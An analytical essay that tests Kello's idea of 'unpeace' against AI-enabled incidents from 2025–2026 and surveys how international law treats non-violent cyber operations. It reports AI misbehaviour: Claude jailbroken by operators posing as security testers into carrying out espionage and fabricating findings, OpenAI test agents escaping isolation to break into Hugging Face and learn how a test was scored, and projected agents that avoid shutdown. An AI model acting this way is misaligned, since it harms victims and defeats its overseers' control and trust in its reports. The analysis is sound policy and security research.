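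The two accounts therefore differ over economic disruption. Stopping a car factory gives nobody an information advantage, so if states did this regularly, that would favour unpeace over the intelligence contest. If states mostly stole secrets, and large disruptions remained rare or turned out to be the work of criminals, Rovner's description would be better. The choice also affects governance. Chesney and colleagues point out that if cyber conflict is intelligence work, new norms are less necessary, because states have already set the rules for such work through long practice.

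### Is it a continuous competition for position?

Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett offer a different theory in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), starting from the fact that computer networks connect everyone. A state's systems are always within reach of its rivals, new weaknesses appear all the time, and a state that waits for an attack before acting loses ground. States therefore keep exploiting one another's weaknesses, mostly to take what they want directly instead of threatening harm to extract a concession.

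Harknett and Smeets develop the argument in *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes*, where they recommend looking at campaigns rather than single incidents. A campaign is a series of coordinated operations that together shift the balance of power. For example, a state might steal parts of a missile-defence design from contractors in several countries. Each theft looks like one company's problem, but the complete design could save the thief years of research.

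The article says that this idea is a better tool than "unpeace" because it shows how operations can be designed to build on one another. That is a little unfair to Kello, who also strongly emphasizes cumulative effects. The main difference is that Kello adds up the harm to the victim, while Harknett and Smeets ask whether the attacker gained relative power. On their account, a prolonged theft of designs could matter a great deal even if it barely affected the victim's economy.

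Their theory also explains why states stay below the threshold of war. An attacker that can gain an advantage through many inconspicuous operations has little reason to attempt a spectacular one. The theory predicts constant activity, whether or not there is a diplomatic crisis, in which separate operations serve a common purpose. Evidence that a state had caught up in an industry or a weapons programme through a long run of linked thefts would favour this account over unpeace. They admit that researchers might instead find much strategic intent but little success.

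The Jaguar Land Rover shutdown is poor evidence for the theory so far. A loss of £1.9 billion is less than 0.1 per cent of Britain's annual output, and nobody has shown that another state gained anything from it. NotPetya hurt Ukraine, but it also damaged Russian firms and brought blame on Moscow.

Kello agrees with this school that the most important conflict happens below the level of war. He disagrees with it about the American policy of persistent engagement, which he criticises for disrupting attackers without penalising them. The factual question in this dispute is whether punishment would make rivals attack less. If the structure of the network causes the activity, as Fischerkeller and his co-authors believe, even heavy penalties for particular attacks should have little effect on the total.

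### Is it subversion, with subversion's limits?

Lennart Maschmeyer, a scholar of cyber conflict, makes the most direct challenge to Kello's claim about damage. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), he argues that hackers, like secret agents before them, find a weakness in an adversary's system and turn the system against its owner. This costs less than using an army, but it depends on staying hidden inside a system that someone else designed and can change. He concludes that improving an operation's speed, intensity or control usually makes at least one of the other two worse.

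Hackers who want to cause a long blackout at a chosen time have to study an electricity network's equipment, gain access to the right machines and test their tools without alerting the operator. That takes months or years, and the operator may discover them first. They can move faster if they settle for a nuisance, such as defacing the operator's website. Or they can release malware that spreads by itself, which may be quick and severe, but they can't be sure where it will stop.

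Maschmeyer tested this on Russian operations against Ukraine. Hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in December 2015 after well over a year of preparation, but engineers restored it within hours. A more sophisticated attack on the grid a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. NotPetya did far more harm, but its makers lost control of it.

This is a serious problem for Kello. NotPetya is his best example of great harm without violence, and on Maschmeyer's account it did that harm partly because it went wrong. A government can't rely on such a weapon to get what it would want from a war. Kello says Russian strategists understand that disruption can achieve greater strategic effect than the destruction of war. Yet Russia invaded Ukraine after eight years of hacking it, as one would expect if the hacking had not achieved enough.

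Kello might answer with Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges. He emphasises how narrowly its makers designed it. It infected computers in many countries but did damage at only one plant. Stuxnet was severe and well controlled, but it took years to prepare, so it also fits Maschmeyer's trade-off. To support unpeace, Kello needs a series of operations that were severe, controlled and possible to mount at short notice, especially ones that won political concessions. It therefore matters to both arguments whether AI agents are loosening the trade-off by doing months of preparation in days.

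### Is any of this new?

The oldest objection to Kello is that states have always acted secretly in the space between war and peace. *Cyber campaigns and strategic outcomes* quotes the political scientist Thomas Rid, who classes political cyberattacks as sophisticated versions of subversion, espionage and sabotage, activities "as old as warfare itself". Rovner agrees that cyberspace operations differ from earlier intelligence work only in degree.

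Kello answers that unpeace, unlike the older methods, does its harm without violence. If this means that non-violent harm is new, it is false. In 1925, Hungarian nationalists forged French banknotes with the help of their country's police chief, partly to hurt France for its role in the peace treaty that broke up Hungary. Non-violent methods could also do serious harm. When Arab governments restricted oil exports in 1973, the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months and importing economies suffered badly, though Kello would probably class an open embargo with sanctions.

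He can defend a narrower claim about doing great economic harm secretly and from a distance without violence. The failed Hungarian plot is a useful comparison. The forgers had to print the notes and carry them abroad in luggage, and Dutch police arrested one of the men almost as soon as he tried to pass a note. NotPetya needed no couriers and reached dozens of countries within a day or so. It is hard to think of an earlier non-violent covert operation that cost its victims billions of dollars so quickly.

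The claim is weaker for politics. Dov Levin, another political scientist, counted 117 times between 1946 and 2000 that the United States or the Soviet Union, and later Russia, intervened in a foreign election to help one side. Their methods included secret money, public threats and promises of aid. Hacking makes it easier to steal a campaign's private papers, but election interference was already common. Kello would have to show that the recent cases did more harm than the old ones, and he has no measure for that.

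### Does unpeace explain anything?

Unpeace explains less than its rivals do. Persistence theory gives a reason why attacks continue in quiet times, and Maschmeyer's theory gives a reason why so many achieve less than the attacker hoped. The concept of unpeace provides no comparable account of who will attack, when, or with what success. Kello observes that attackers can expect little punishment if they avoid physical destruction on the scale of war, but that follows from how governments treat war and would be true whatever the conduct below that threshold was called.

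His one distinctive explanation is that Western governments fail to punish these attacks because their laws and doctrines recognise only war and peace. Gary Corn, a former general counsel to US Cyber Command, told him that legal uncertainty in the grey zone causes "decision delay and often paralysis". There are simpler explanations for Britain's silence over Jaguar Land Rover, although it looks like a case of this. Uren thinks that Britain can do little more to a country that is already under heavy sanctions and fighting a war. Leiserson (2026), in *What's in a Norm?*, suspects that British officials have avoided naming a culprit so they don't have to decide on a response. Either explanation could hold even if officials understood that the attack was neither war nor peace.

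Unpeace is therefore mainly a name for a range of conduct, but it could still be a basis for rules. The crime of theft doesn't explain why people steal, yet courts can apply it because they can usually establish whether somebody took something that wasn't theirs. A category for unpeace would likewise have to rest on facts that a government can establish in time to act on them. More than a year after the attack on Jaguar Land Rover stopped its factories, Britain has a fair idea of the cost, but nobody has publicly established whether the attack served a rivalry between states. Without that fact, the shutdown can't be classified as unpeace.

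## What has AI-enabled disruption done, and is it unpeace?

Five events between September 2025 and October 2026 are a better test of whether unpeace describes what AI-enabled operations do than the attacks on Estonia and the NotPetya malware, which came years before AI agents. A Chinese group used an AI model to spy on companies and governments. The American government forced the AI developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. During a test, agents from another developer, OpenAI, broke into a different company. Russian and Iranian propagandists used ChatGPT. Hackers whom the FBI links to North Korea stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange.

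Kello counts conduct as unpeace if it does more harm than states tolerate from a rival in peacetime, involves no violence or threat of violence, and forms part of a rivalry. None of the five events was violent, but none clearly meets both the harm and rivalry conditions.

### Spying and propaganda: rivalry with little visible harm

The Chinese campaign is the best-documented case of a state-linked group handing most of an operation to AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days investigating it and banning the accounts.

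The human operators picked the targets and got Claude to cooperate by posing as security testers. Claude then mapped the networks, found weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators kept a few decisions, such as when to move from looking to breaking in and what data to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reading its findings and approving the break-in.

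Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but it confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Most of their other tools were standard open-source programs that security testers use.

The only harm Anthropic describes is data theft. It reports no outage or financial loss. Kello counts some espionage as unpeace, but his examples, such as SolarWinds, are much larger. A handful of thefts isn't comparable unless the stolen secrets were unusually valuable, and nobody has said they were. The campaign is probably part of a rivalry, although Anthropic hasn't published its evidence for saying that the Chinese government sponsored the group.

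Rovner's idea of an intelligence contest describes this campaign better than unpeace does, because a rival service tried to steal secrets and stay hidden. Anthropic also saw signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for later use, which is the sort of patient positioning Rovner expects.

The propaganda campaigns also did too little harm to count as unpeace. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. By its account, the Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished under the journalists' names in about a dozen outlets. They also posted AI-written comments on social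 media, which seem to have attracted little attention.

Some of the Russian claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them. A denial is evidence that a story reached people the officials cared about, but it doesn't show how many believed it. The Iranian total is also a measure of output, at about eight articles per outlet. These figures don't show how much political damage the operations did. But Levin found election interference to be common, so it would be hard to argue that about a hundred planted articles do more harm than states are used to.

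AI's contribution was fairly narrow in both operations. Front organisations and invented journalists are old methods that need people to run them. The forged documents are more interesting for Kello's argument, because he treats the hack-and-leak operation as the clearest break with traditional spying, and a forger with a language model can fake a leak without hacking anyone. Forged leaks predate AI, as do forgers who write good Spanish, but a model makes fluent forgeries much easier to produce.

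### The Binance theft: great harm that Kello would class as crime

Binance's loss was far larger than any reported in the other four cases. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's account of the hack. In June 2026, a Binance engineer downloaded a developer tool the hackers had tampered with. Binance found the infection and replaced his computer, but the hackers had already learned who his colleagues were and what he worked on. In September they offered another engineer a job at a fake company, put him through several rounds of interviews and sent him a coding test containing malware.

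On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two more developers. Nine days later they emptied the exchange's internet-connected wallets, draining the first five wallets of one currency within four minutes.

AI therefore helped with one step of a five-month operation. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacked tool was the only new thing about the attack, and said of the other steps that "none of it required a model" (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). The laundering also looked automated, because the hackers moved the money through about 12,000 wallets and opened a new one every 25 seconds. But Tom Robinson of Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, thought ordinary programmed automation under human oversight was more likely than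 an AI agent (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

It is doubtful, then, that AI did a material part of the work. North Korean hackers were already stealing huge sums, and the FBI holds the same group responsible for taking $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. Segal's observation matters more for the future, because many companies are now installing AI tools that have access to their developers' machines, and anyone who gets control of such a tool gets that access too.

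The harm is large but smaller than the headline figure. By 3 November the industry and the authorities had frozen or intercepted around $2.85 billion, which leaves a loss of about $3.45 billion. The exchange closed for several days, and Binance promised to cover its customers' losses out of its own funds. The remaining loss still exceeds the estimated cost of the Jaguar Land Rover shutdown, but that shutdown stopped cars from being made, while a theft transfers wealth that already exists. Much of the damage from a theft depends on what the thieves do with the money.

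The consequences of this theft could be serious. Cynthia Kaiser, the former FBI official, told followers that North Korea uses stolen money to pay for weapons of mass destruction. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports that American agencies have repeatedly given the same warning. North Korea denies responsibility for the theft.

Even if the FBI is right, the Binance theft is a crime under Kello's classification, like the North Korean thefts from South Korean exchanges. It fits a political rivalry less well than those thefts do, because Binance has customers all over the world and the hackers, who wanted money, don't seem to have been targeting any one country. Unpeace therefore leaves out the biggest AI-era loss, which is a problem for anyone who wants the category to cover the worst ones.

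Attribution gets harder once the stolen money changes hands. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers for the security company DTEX, told Greig that this group quickly sells what it steals to Chinese criminals for a lump sum or a percentage. Anyone tracing the coins a few days later may be watching a private gang, with the state no longer involved.

### Hugging Face: a break-in that nobody ordered

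In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some of their safeguards and put them in an environment that should have had no internet access. The models reached the internet anyway, inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems. OpenAI (2026) says the evidence points to models "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal.

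METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they were trying more to learn how OpenAI scored the test than to steal the answers. OpenAI's account differs slightly, but in neither account were the agents trying to hurt Hugging Face.

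AI did almost all the work in this attack. People set only the test, and the agents found the target themselves, whereas in the Chinese campaign a person chose each target and approved each break-in.

The agents did little damage. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July and reports that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack noticed that the agents ran every potentially destructive command to the company's cloud systems in a mode that only simulates the result. The agents read five customer datasets and got into accounts on four other services. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace passwords, but it found no tampering with its public models and data. Nobody has published a figure for the attack's cost.

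The break-in therefore doesn't meet the harm condition for unpeace, and it wouldn't meet the rivalry condition even if the damage had been enormous. No state was involved, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Kello doesn't list intent as a separate condition, but a rivalry requires someone to be trying to get the better of someone else. Ünver reports that Kello's 2017 book allows for accidental escalation, but an accident can only escalate an existing conflict, and OpenAI had no conflict with Hugging Face.

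The attack may have been foreseeable even though nobody ordered it. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that poor security had made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but told the public about only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims yet. If California is right, the attack most resembles a chemical leak at a badly run factory, where the owner is to blame without having attacked anyone.

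### The export-control order: a government acting on its own company

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, the laws that restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, and forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from all its customers. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the outcome a licensing system in practice.

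AI wasn't used to cause this disruption, so it isn't AI-enabled, but it belongs in the comparison because it had an effect that a hostile hacker might want. A company anywhere in the world that had built its customer service on one of those models lost access to the model overnight and waited 19 days to get it back. Nobody has published an estimate of what that cost.

Kello would presumably class the order with sanctions, his standard example of normal peacetime pressure. If anything, it is further from unpeace than most sanctions, because it also applied to American customers and there is no sign that Washington wanted a concession from another state. It looks like lawful pressure by a government on a company under its own jurisdiction. Leonard's broader concept, in which any link between countries can become a weapon, would cover such an order more easily, particularly if a future government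 withdrew a model from a single country during a trade dispute.

### How the cases compare

| Case | More harm than states tolerate in peacetime? | Free of violence and threats? | Part of a rivalry? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign, September 2025 | Not shown; data stolen in a handful of intrusions | Yes | Yes, if Anthropic identified the group correctly | Espionage; fails for want of harm |
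| Export-control order, June 2026 | Not shown; customers lost two models for 19 days | Yes | No sign of one | Lawful state pressure |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | No; five customer datasets read, no tampering found | Yes | No | Accident; fails for want of harm, a hostile state and intent |
| Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, reported October 2026 | Not shown; limited reach, no measured effect | Yes | Yes, if the two governments were behind them | Propaganda; fails for want of harm |
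| Binance theft, October 2026 | Probably; about $6.3 billion stolen, nearly half of it frozen | Yes | Doubtful; the motive was money | Ordinary crime, on Kello's classification |

These five cases are a skewed sample of what AI has done, because Anthropic and OpenAI can see only the misuse of their own models, and they publish what they catch. An operation that ran on someone else's model and stayed secret would not be in the table. The cases therefore show that nobody has yet documented a good example of AI-enabled unpeace, but they can't show that it doesn't happen.

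A category that covered these events would have to relax one of Kello's conditions. Lowering the threshold of harm would include the Chinese and propaganda campaigns, but also most of the spying and propaganda that states have practised for a century. Dropping the requirement of rivalry would include the Binance theft, but also attacks by every large ransomware gang, and the category would then have no obvious limit.

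Job losses from commercial adoption of AI fall outside unpeace because the companies are trying to save money and have no adversary. If thousands of companies replace their call-centre staff with AI models, the lost wages could easily exceed the damage from any cyberattack so far, without any violence. Workers may need help from labour law, taxation or welfare policy, but none of these depends on finding an aggressor. A definition of unpeace that included these job losses would no longer have much to do with conflict.

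A more promising test would be whether someone interfered with a computer system without permission. It would cover both the Binance and Hugging Face cases, whatever the motive, and exclude job losses and the export-control order. But the resulting category would no longer be Kello's concept, because it would treat a state's attack, a robbery and an accident alike.

### What the models can do in tests

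The newest models can do much more in tests than anyone has reported them doing in the real world. The best public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that builds simulated company networks and tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on them, from first foothold to final objective. An attack on one of the smaller networks takes 32 steps. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete this attack in April 2026, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

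Less than eight months later, on 1 December 2026, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never succeeded. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

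Three things made the task easier than a real attack. The models ran with their safeguards off, a set-up mistake gave them more initial access than the institute had intended, and nobody was defending the network. The lack of defenders probably matters most. AISI says that its networks also have no defensive software and that models face no penalty for setting off alerts. Agents do much of their work by trial and error, which tends to set off alerts. At Hugging Face, the company's monitoring detected the agents and its staff stopped them, but a test without defenders can't show how often that would happen.

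Such tests can also make a model look safer than it is, so failing a hard one is poor evidence that a model can't do damage. GPT-5.6 Sol never beat the hardest test network, yet it was one of the models that broke into Hugging Face. In that attack, it had help from a more capable prototype, and hundreds of agents took part. Real companies also have weak spots that the institute had removed from its test network.

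A March 2026 report describes a further step, which it calls "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents". These are AI systems that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight, as skilfully as a sophisticated criminal group and possibly an intelligence agency. Besides breaking in, such an agent would have to keep its own computers running, coordinate its copies, obtain money and processing power, avoid shutdown, and improve its methods as defenders adapted. The institute's December result concerns breaking in and provides almost no evidence about the other abilities.

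The March report suggests 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when these agents become feasible. It extends two trends, a doubling of AI's ability at software tasks every seven months and at cyber tasks every eight, and calls this method naive. The range may be too late, because in February 2026 AISI put the doubling time for cyber tasks at 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The same number of doublings at that rate would bring the range forward to roughly 2027 or 2028. Both estimates assume that performance on timed tasks predicts whether an agent could survive for months on its own, which nobody has tested.

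These results can't count as unpeace, because Kello's definition concerns harm that a rival has done, and a model that breaks into a simulated company has harmed nobody. The results still matter for governance, since rules take years to negotiate and governments may want them in place before someone uses the capability to cause damage.

### What AI changes

#### Cheaper repetition

The clearest change so far is that attackers can afford many failed attempts. At the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, 1,000 attempts would cost $168,000. If only one in 50 succeeded against companies with real defenders, that would still produce 20 intrusions at $8,400 each. The success rate is invented, and the calculation leaves out the cost of obtaining a model without safeguards, but the example shows why a low success rate protects a country less than it used to. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*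 (2026) drew the same lesson from the July attack, saying that such tools lower the cost of "a broad, patient, multi-stage campaign".

This makes Kello's emphasis on cumulative harm more relevant, but also makes the harm harder to count. The agents at Hugging Face took 17,600 actions, which most people would call one incident. If a state's agents spread the same number of actions across 5,000 small firms and did $20,000 of damage to each, the total would be $100 million. No single firm's loss would interest a foreign ministry, so somebody would have to notice the pattern before anyone could call it a campaign.

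#### More actors

Anthropic expects less experienced and less wealthy groups to be able to mount large attacks. The March report predicts more specifically that a middling criminal gang might gain network intrusion skills that only the elite hacking unit of America's National Security Agency once had.

How quickly this happens depends partly on open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. In 2025 they trailed the best models at cyber tasks by six to ten months. AISI has since found a smaller gap, but warns that open-weight models may not match the most recent jumps as fast. Anthropic could investigate the Chinese campaign and ban the accounts because the group used Anthropic's own service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, there would have been no accounts to ban, and there might have been no public report.

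Better hacking doesn't remove every obstacle. The Binance hackers also needed a convincing fake employer and people who could launder billions of dollars. A new gang with a good model would have neither at first. But for crimes that need no laundering, such as wrecking a competitor's records, hacking skill may have been the main limit.

The concept of unpeace becomes harder to apply as private groups become more capable, because its condition of rivalry depends on knowing who the attacker was. When only a few governments could carry out a sophisticated attack, its sophistication suggested that a state was responsible. Kaiser partly relies on this reasoning when she suspects the Kremlin in the Jaguar Land Rover attack because the ransomware was unusually advanced. Sophistication is weaker evidence of a state attacker as more people can rent or download the same capabilities.

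#### Faster action

Maschmeyer thinks hackers must trade off speed, intensity and control, and the clear gain from AI agents is in speed. Russian hackers prepared for well over a year before they cut off Ukrainian electricity in 2015, and the Binance hackers needed five months. OpenAI's agents got inside a well-run technology company within days of starting their attack, and nobody had done any groundwork for them.

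Control has not improved in the same way. OpenAI's agents attacked a company that no person had chosen, and Claude gave its Chinese operators false reports of success. The Chinese campaign's sustained activity also eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. None of the AI-enabled operations stopped a factory or closed a bank, so there is no evidence yet about intensity. These cases do not contradict Maschmeyer's trade-off, and Kello still has no example of an operation that was quick, severe and under control. The institute's December result gives reason to expect that somebody will attempt one.

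Defenders can also use AI to act faster. Hugging Face used it to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters, which couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder, blocked the analysis of the attackers' commands. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. The easy availability of such models, which helps attackers avoid bans, also let Hugging Face investigate quickly.

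#### Harm that nobody ordered

Software has caused accidental harm for decades. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected about a tenth of the computers then on the internet within a day. Like NotPetya, it spread without choosing its targets. The agents in July, by contrast, inferred which company might have what they were looking for and then attacked that company, so to the victim the attack looked deliberate.

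Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI said the agents were its own. The target was a private company, and the five days of uncertainty did no great damage. If the agents had broken into a defence ministry's contractor during a diplomatic crisis, officials would have had to decide how to treat a skilful, persistent and apparently deliberate intrusion, and a hostile government would have been the natural suspect. OpenAI might not have been able to correct them in time. According to Forlini, Reuters reported that OpenAI realised its models were involved only after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

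## Do the laws of war cover disruption without violence?

An operation that shuts down a country's banks without physically damaging anything might be "force" under the UN Charter, an "attack" under international humanitarian law (IHL), both or neither. The two bodies of law developed around invasions and bombardment, and governments disagree about how each applies to such an operation.

### What counts as force

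Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force", and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The Charter defines neither "force" nor "armed attack".

When governments drafted the Charter in 1945, Brazil proposed banning economic coercion along with armed force, but the conference rejected the proposal. CCDCOE's *Use of force*, an entry in an online legal guide from NATO's cyber defence research centre in Tallinn, cites this history as a reason to read "force" as armed force or something comparable to it.

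Lawyers decide what is comparable by looking at an operation's "scale and effects", which means roughly how large it is and what kind of harm it does. The phrase comes from the International Court of Justice's 1986 Nicaragua judgment, which used it to separate armed attacks from lesser acts such as a minor border incident. The court was discussing armed bands that cross a frontier, but lawyers have since applied the test to cyber operations, using it for the lower threshold, the use of force, as well as for armed attack.

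The *Tallinn Manual* did much to establish this approach. The first edition (2013) covered only the most severe cyber operations, and the second (2017) added everyday ones below the threshold of force, according to CCDCOE's page on the manual. Nineteen experts wrote the second edition under the direction of Michael Schmitt, an American law professor. It represents only their views and is not binding, but governments often refer to it when they explain their own positions.

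Some operations are easy to classify, such as malware that makes two trains collide, because they do the same harm a bomb would. For harder cases, the manual lists eight factors. The most important is severity. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* explains that physical harm to people or property is enough by itself, while minor inconvenience is not. Between those extremes, a lawyer asks how soon the harm appears, how directly the operation caused it, how deeply the hackers got into protected systems and whether anyone can measure the damage. It also matters whether the operation is military in character and whether a state is involved. The last factor, "presumptive legality", weighs against calling an operation force if international law generally permits that kind of conduct, as it does propaganda and economic pressure.

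The factors have no set weights, and the Dutch government points out that they are not binding criteria. Suppose the Kremlin had ordered the attack on Jaguar Land Rover. The hackers got deep into the company's systems, and the loss was large and roughly measurable. But they hurt nobody, destroyed no machinery and hit a private carmaker rather than a function of the state. Most lawyers would probably say that this was not a use of force, though the factors do not require that conclusion.

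A third edition of the manual is still in preparation. According to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Tallinn Workshops on International Law and Cyber Operations* (2023), the editors planned to finish the manuscript in 2026 and publish it in 2027. Until then, the current edition is the one from 2017, which is older than AI agents and most of the national positions below. Schmitt is also leading a separate project, the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, which is projected to continue into 2027.

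### Can economic harm alone be force?

Several governments now say an operation that causes no physical damage might count as force, or even as an armed attack. Most of these statements appear in the guide's entry on force or in its companion, CCDCOE's *Self-defence*, but Denmark's comes from its position paper.

| State and year | Position on harm without physical damage |
|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2019 | Force "cannot be ruled out" if an operation has "a very serious financial or economic impact" |
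| France, 2019 | An operation could be an armed attack if it caused "considerable physical or economic damage" |
| Finland, 2020 | Whether the collapse of a financial system could equal an armed attack "merits further consideration" |
| Israel, 2020 | Expected physical damage, injury or death can make an operation force; there may be "room to further examine" other harm |
| United States, 2020 | Pentagon lawyers look for injury or damage that would be force if it came from "a missile or a mine" |
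| Italy, 2021 | Whether mere loss of function counts is "a controversial one" |
| Norway, 2021 | Sabotage of the banking system, or "widespread economic effects and destabilisation", may be force |
| Singapore, 2021 | A "sustained and long-term outage" of critical infrastructure might be an armed attack |
| Denmark, 2023 | A malfunctioning financial system could bring an operation within Article 2(4) if it "leads to significant economic damage" |
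| Ireland, 2023 | "Significant impairment of functionality of critical infrastructure" may be force |

Only the Netherlands, France, Norway and Denmark accept that economic damage by itself might be enough. Ireland and Singapore refer to infrastructure that stops working, which is a narrower condition, though such a failure would usually cost money. The broader view has a good deal of support within NATO. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* reports that a CCDCOE survey of the positions allies had published by early 2026 found that many would weigh severe non-physical harm, including economic harm.

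These statements are cautious, and none gives a figure. Governments have also been reluctant to use them. As of 2022, CCDCOE knew of no victim state that had called a non-destructive operation against its infrastructure a use of force. Albania perhaps came closest that year, when it accused Iran of aggression after an attack on its government's computer systems. Albania broke off diplomatic relations but did not respond with force.

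The Dutch position is also in tension with advice that the Netherlands itself cites. The Netherlands holds that an operation's effects, rather than its method, decide whether it is force, but the advice is that freezing assets or suspending trade has never counted as force, however much harm it does. So a hack might be force when an embargo that costs the victim just as much is not. This can be defended on the grounds that a state is generally free to stop trading with another but not to break into its banks, though that defence depends on the method.

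The risk of escalation is a better argument against the broader view. Finland notes that the Charter's purpose is to prevent armed conflict from escalating. If an operation that made a bank collapse counted as an armed attack, the victim state could lawfully respond with lethal missile strikes, provided they were necessary and proportionate, even though the operation had killed nobody. Some participants in the Estonian workshops, which brought together CCDCOE's member and partner countries, also feared that lower thresholds for cyber operations would weaken the rules on force elsewhere. These seem good reasons to keep the threshold of armed attack high, even if some economic sabotage counts as unlawful force.

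The United States treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack, a position Harold Koh restated in 2012 as the State Department's legal adviser. This matters most for small acts of destruction. If a foreign state's malware wrecked the pumps at one small waterworks, the American view might allow a limited forcible response where Germany's would not. It makes little difference for a bank outage, because American lawyers would first look for physical damage and find none.

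CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* considers a state whose intelligence service secretly gains control of a neighbour's electricity network and cuts off tens of thousands of households, many of them for days. Nobody is hurt and nothing breaks. The analysis finds it doubtful that this is a use of force and unlikely that it is an armed attack. A minority of the Tallinn experts, however, would have called severe disruption of critical infrastructure an armed attack even without destruction.

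Their view wouldn't help this victim much, because investigators identify the culprit only after the power is back on, when force is no longer necessary to stop the attack. The victim could still take the case to the UN Security Council, which can order measures against any threat to the peace. If the culprit were a permanent member or a close ally of one, a veto would probably block those measures.

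### Adding small attacks together

Under the accumulation theory, several incidents that are each too minor to be an armed attack can together amount to one. France accepts this for coordinated cyberattacks that come from one entity or from several acting in concert, and Singapore takes much the same position. NATO's leaders declared at their Brussels summit in June 2021 that significant cumulative cyber activity might, in certain circumstances, amount to an armed attack. The declaration set no threshold and left the allies to decide case by case.

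The International Court of Justice has considered, but not clearly adopted, the idea that several smaller incidents can together count as an armed attack. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the United States relied on a series of incidents in the Persian Gulf to justify destroying Iranian oil installations. The court held that even taken together, the incidents did not amount to an armed attack on the United States.

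Accumulation makes it easier for the victim to argue that a response is necessary. In the blackout scenario the danger had passed, but a state that has suffered forty linked attacks has good reason to expect another. The victim also has more to prove, however. The Netherlands holds that any state needs convincing proof of who was responsible before it uses force in self-defence, and under the accumulation theory the victim would need that proof for enough of the forty attacks to amount together to an armed attack. One participant in the Estonian workshops doubted that this would ever happen in practice, because defenders improve between attacks.

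Adding attacks together increases the scale of the harm but does not change its kind. If a state's AI agents cost thousands of small firms a little money each, the total is still economic damage. A government that counts only physical destruction will find none, however many firms it includes. The theory therefore helps with non-violent disruption only if combined with something like the French or Singaporean view that non-physical harm can count. Kello's proposal to punish cumulative harm is a separate matter, since punishment need not involve force.

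### Stuxnet: destruction without a clear answer

The first *Tallinn Manual* expresses less doubt about Stuxnet than Kello does. Its experts agreed that destroying the Iranian centrifuges was a use of force, but only some of them thought it was also an armed attack. Nobody died and the damage was confined to one plant, so it is unclear whether it was among the gravest uses of force. The United States doesn't distinguish armed attacks from other uses of force, so on its view Stuxnet would be an armed attack, even though the US government is widely reported to have helped make the malware.

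Iran did not publicly claim a right to respond in self-defence. In 2019, France wrote that no state had ever classed a cyberattack on itself as an armed attack. The following year, Iran's armed forces published a position that treats "widespread and grave" material damage as a use of force. It is unclear whether damage at a single site would count as widespread.

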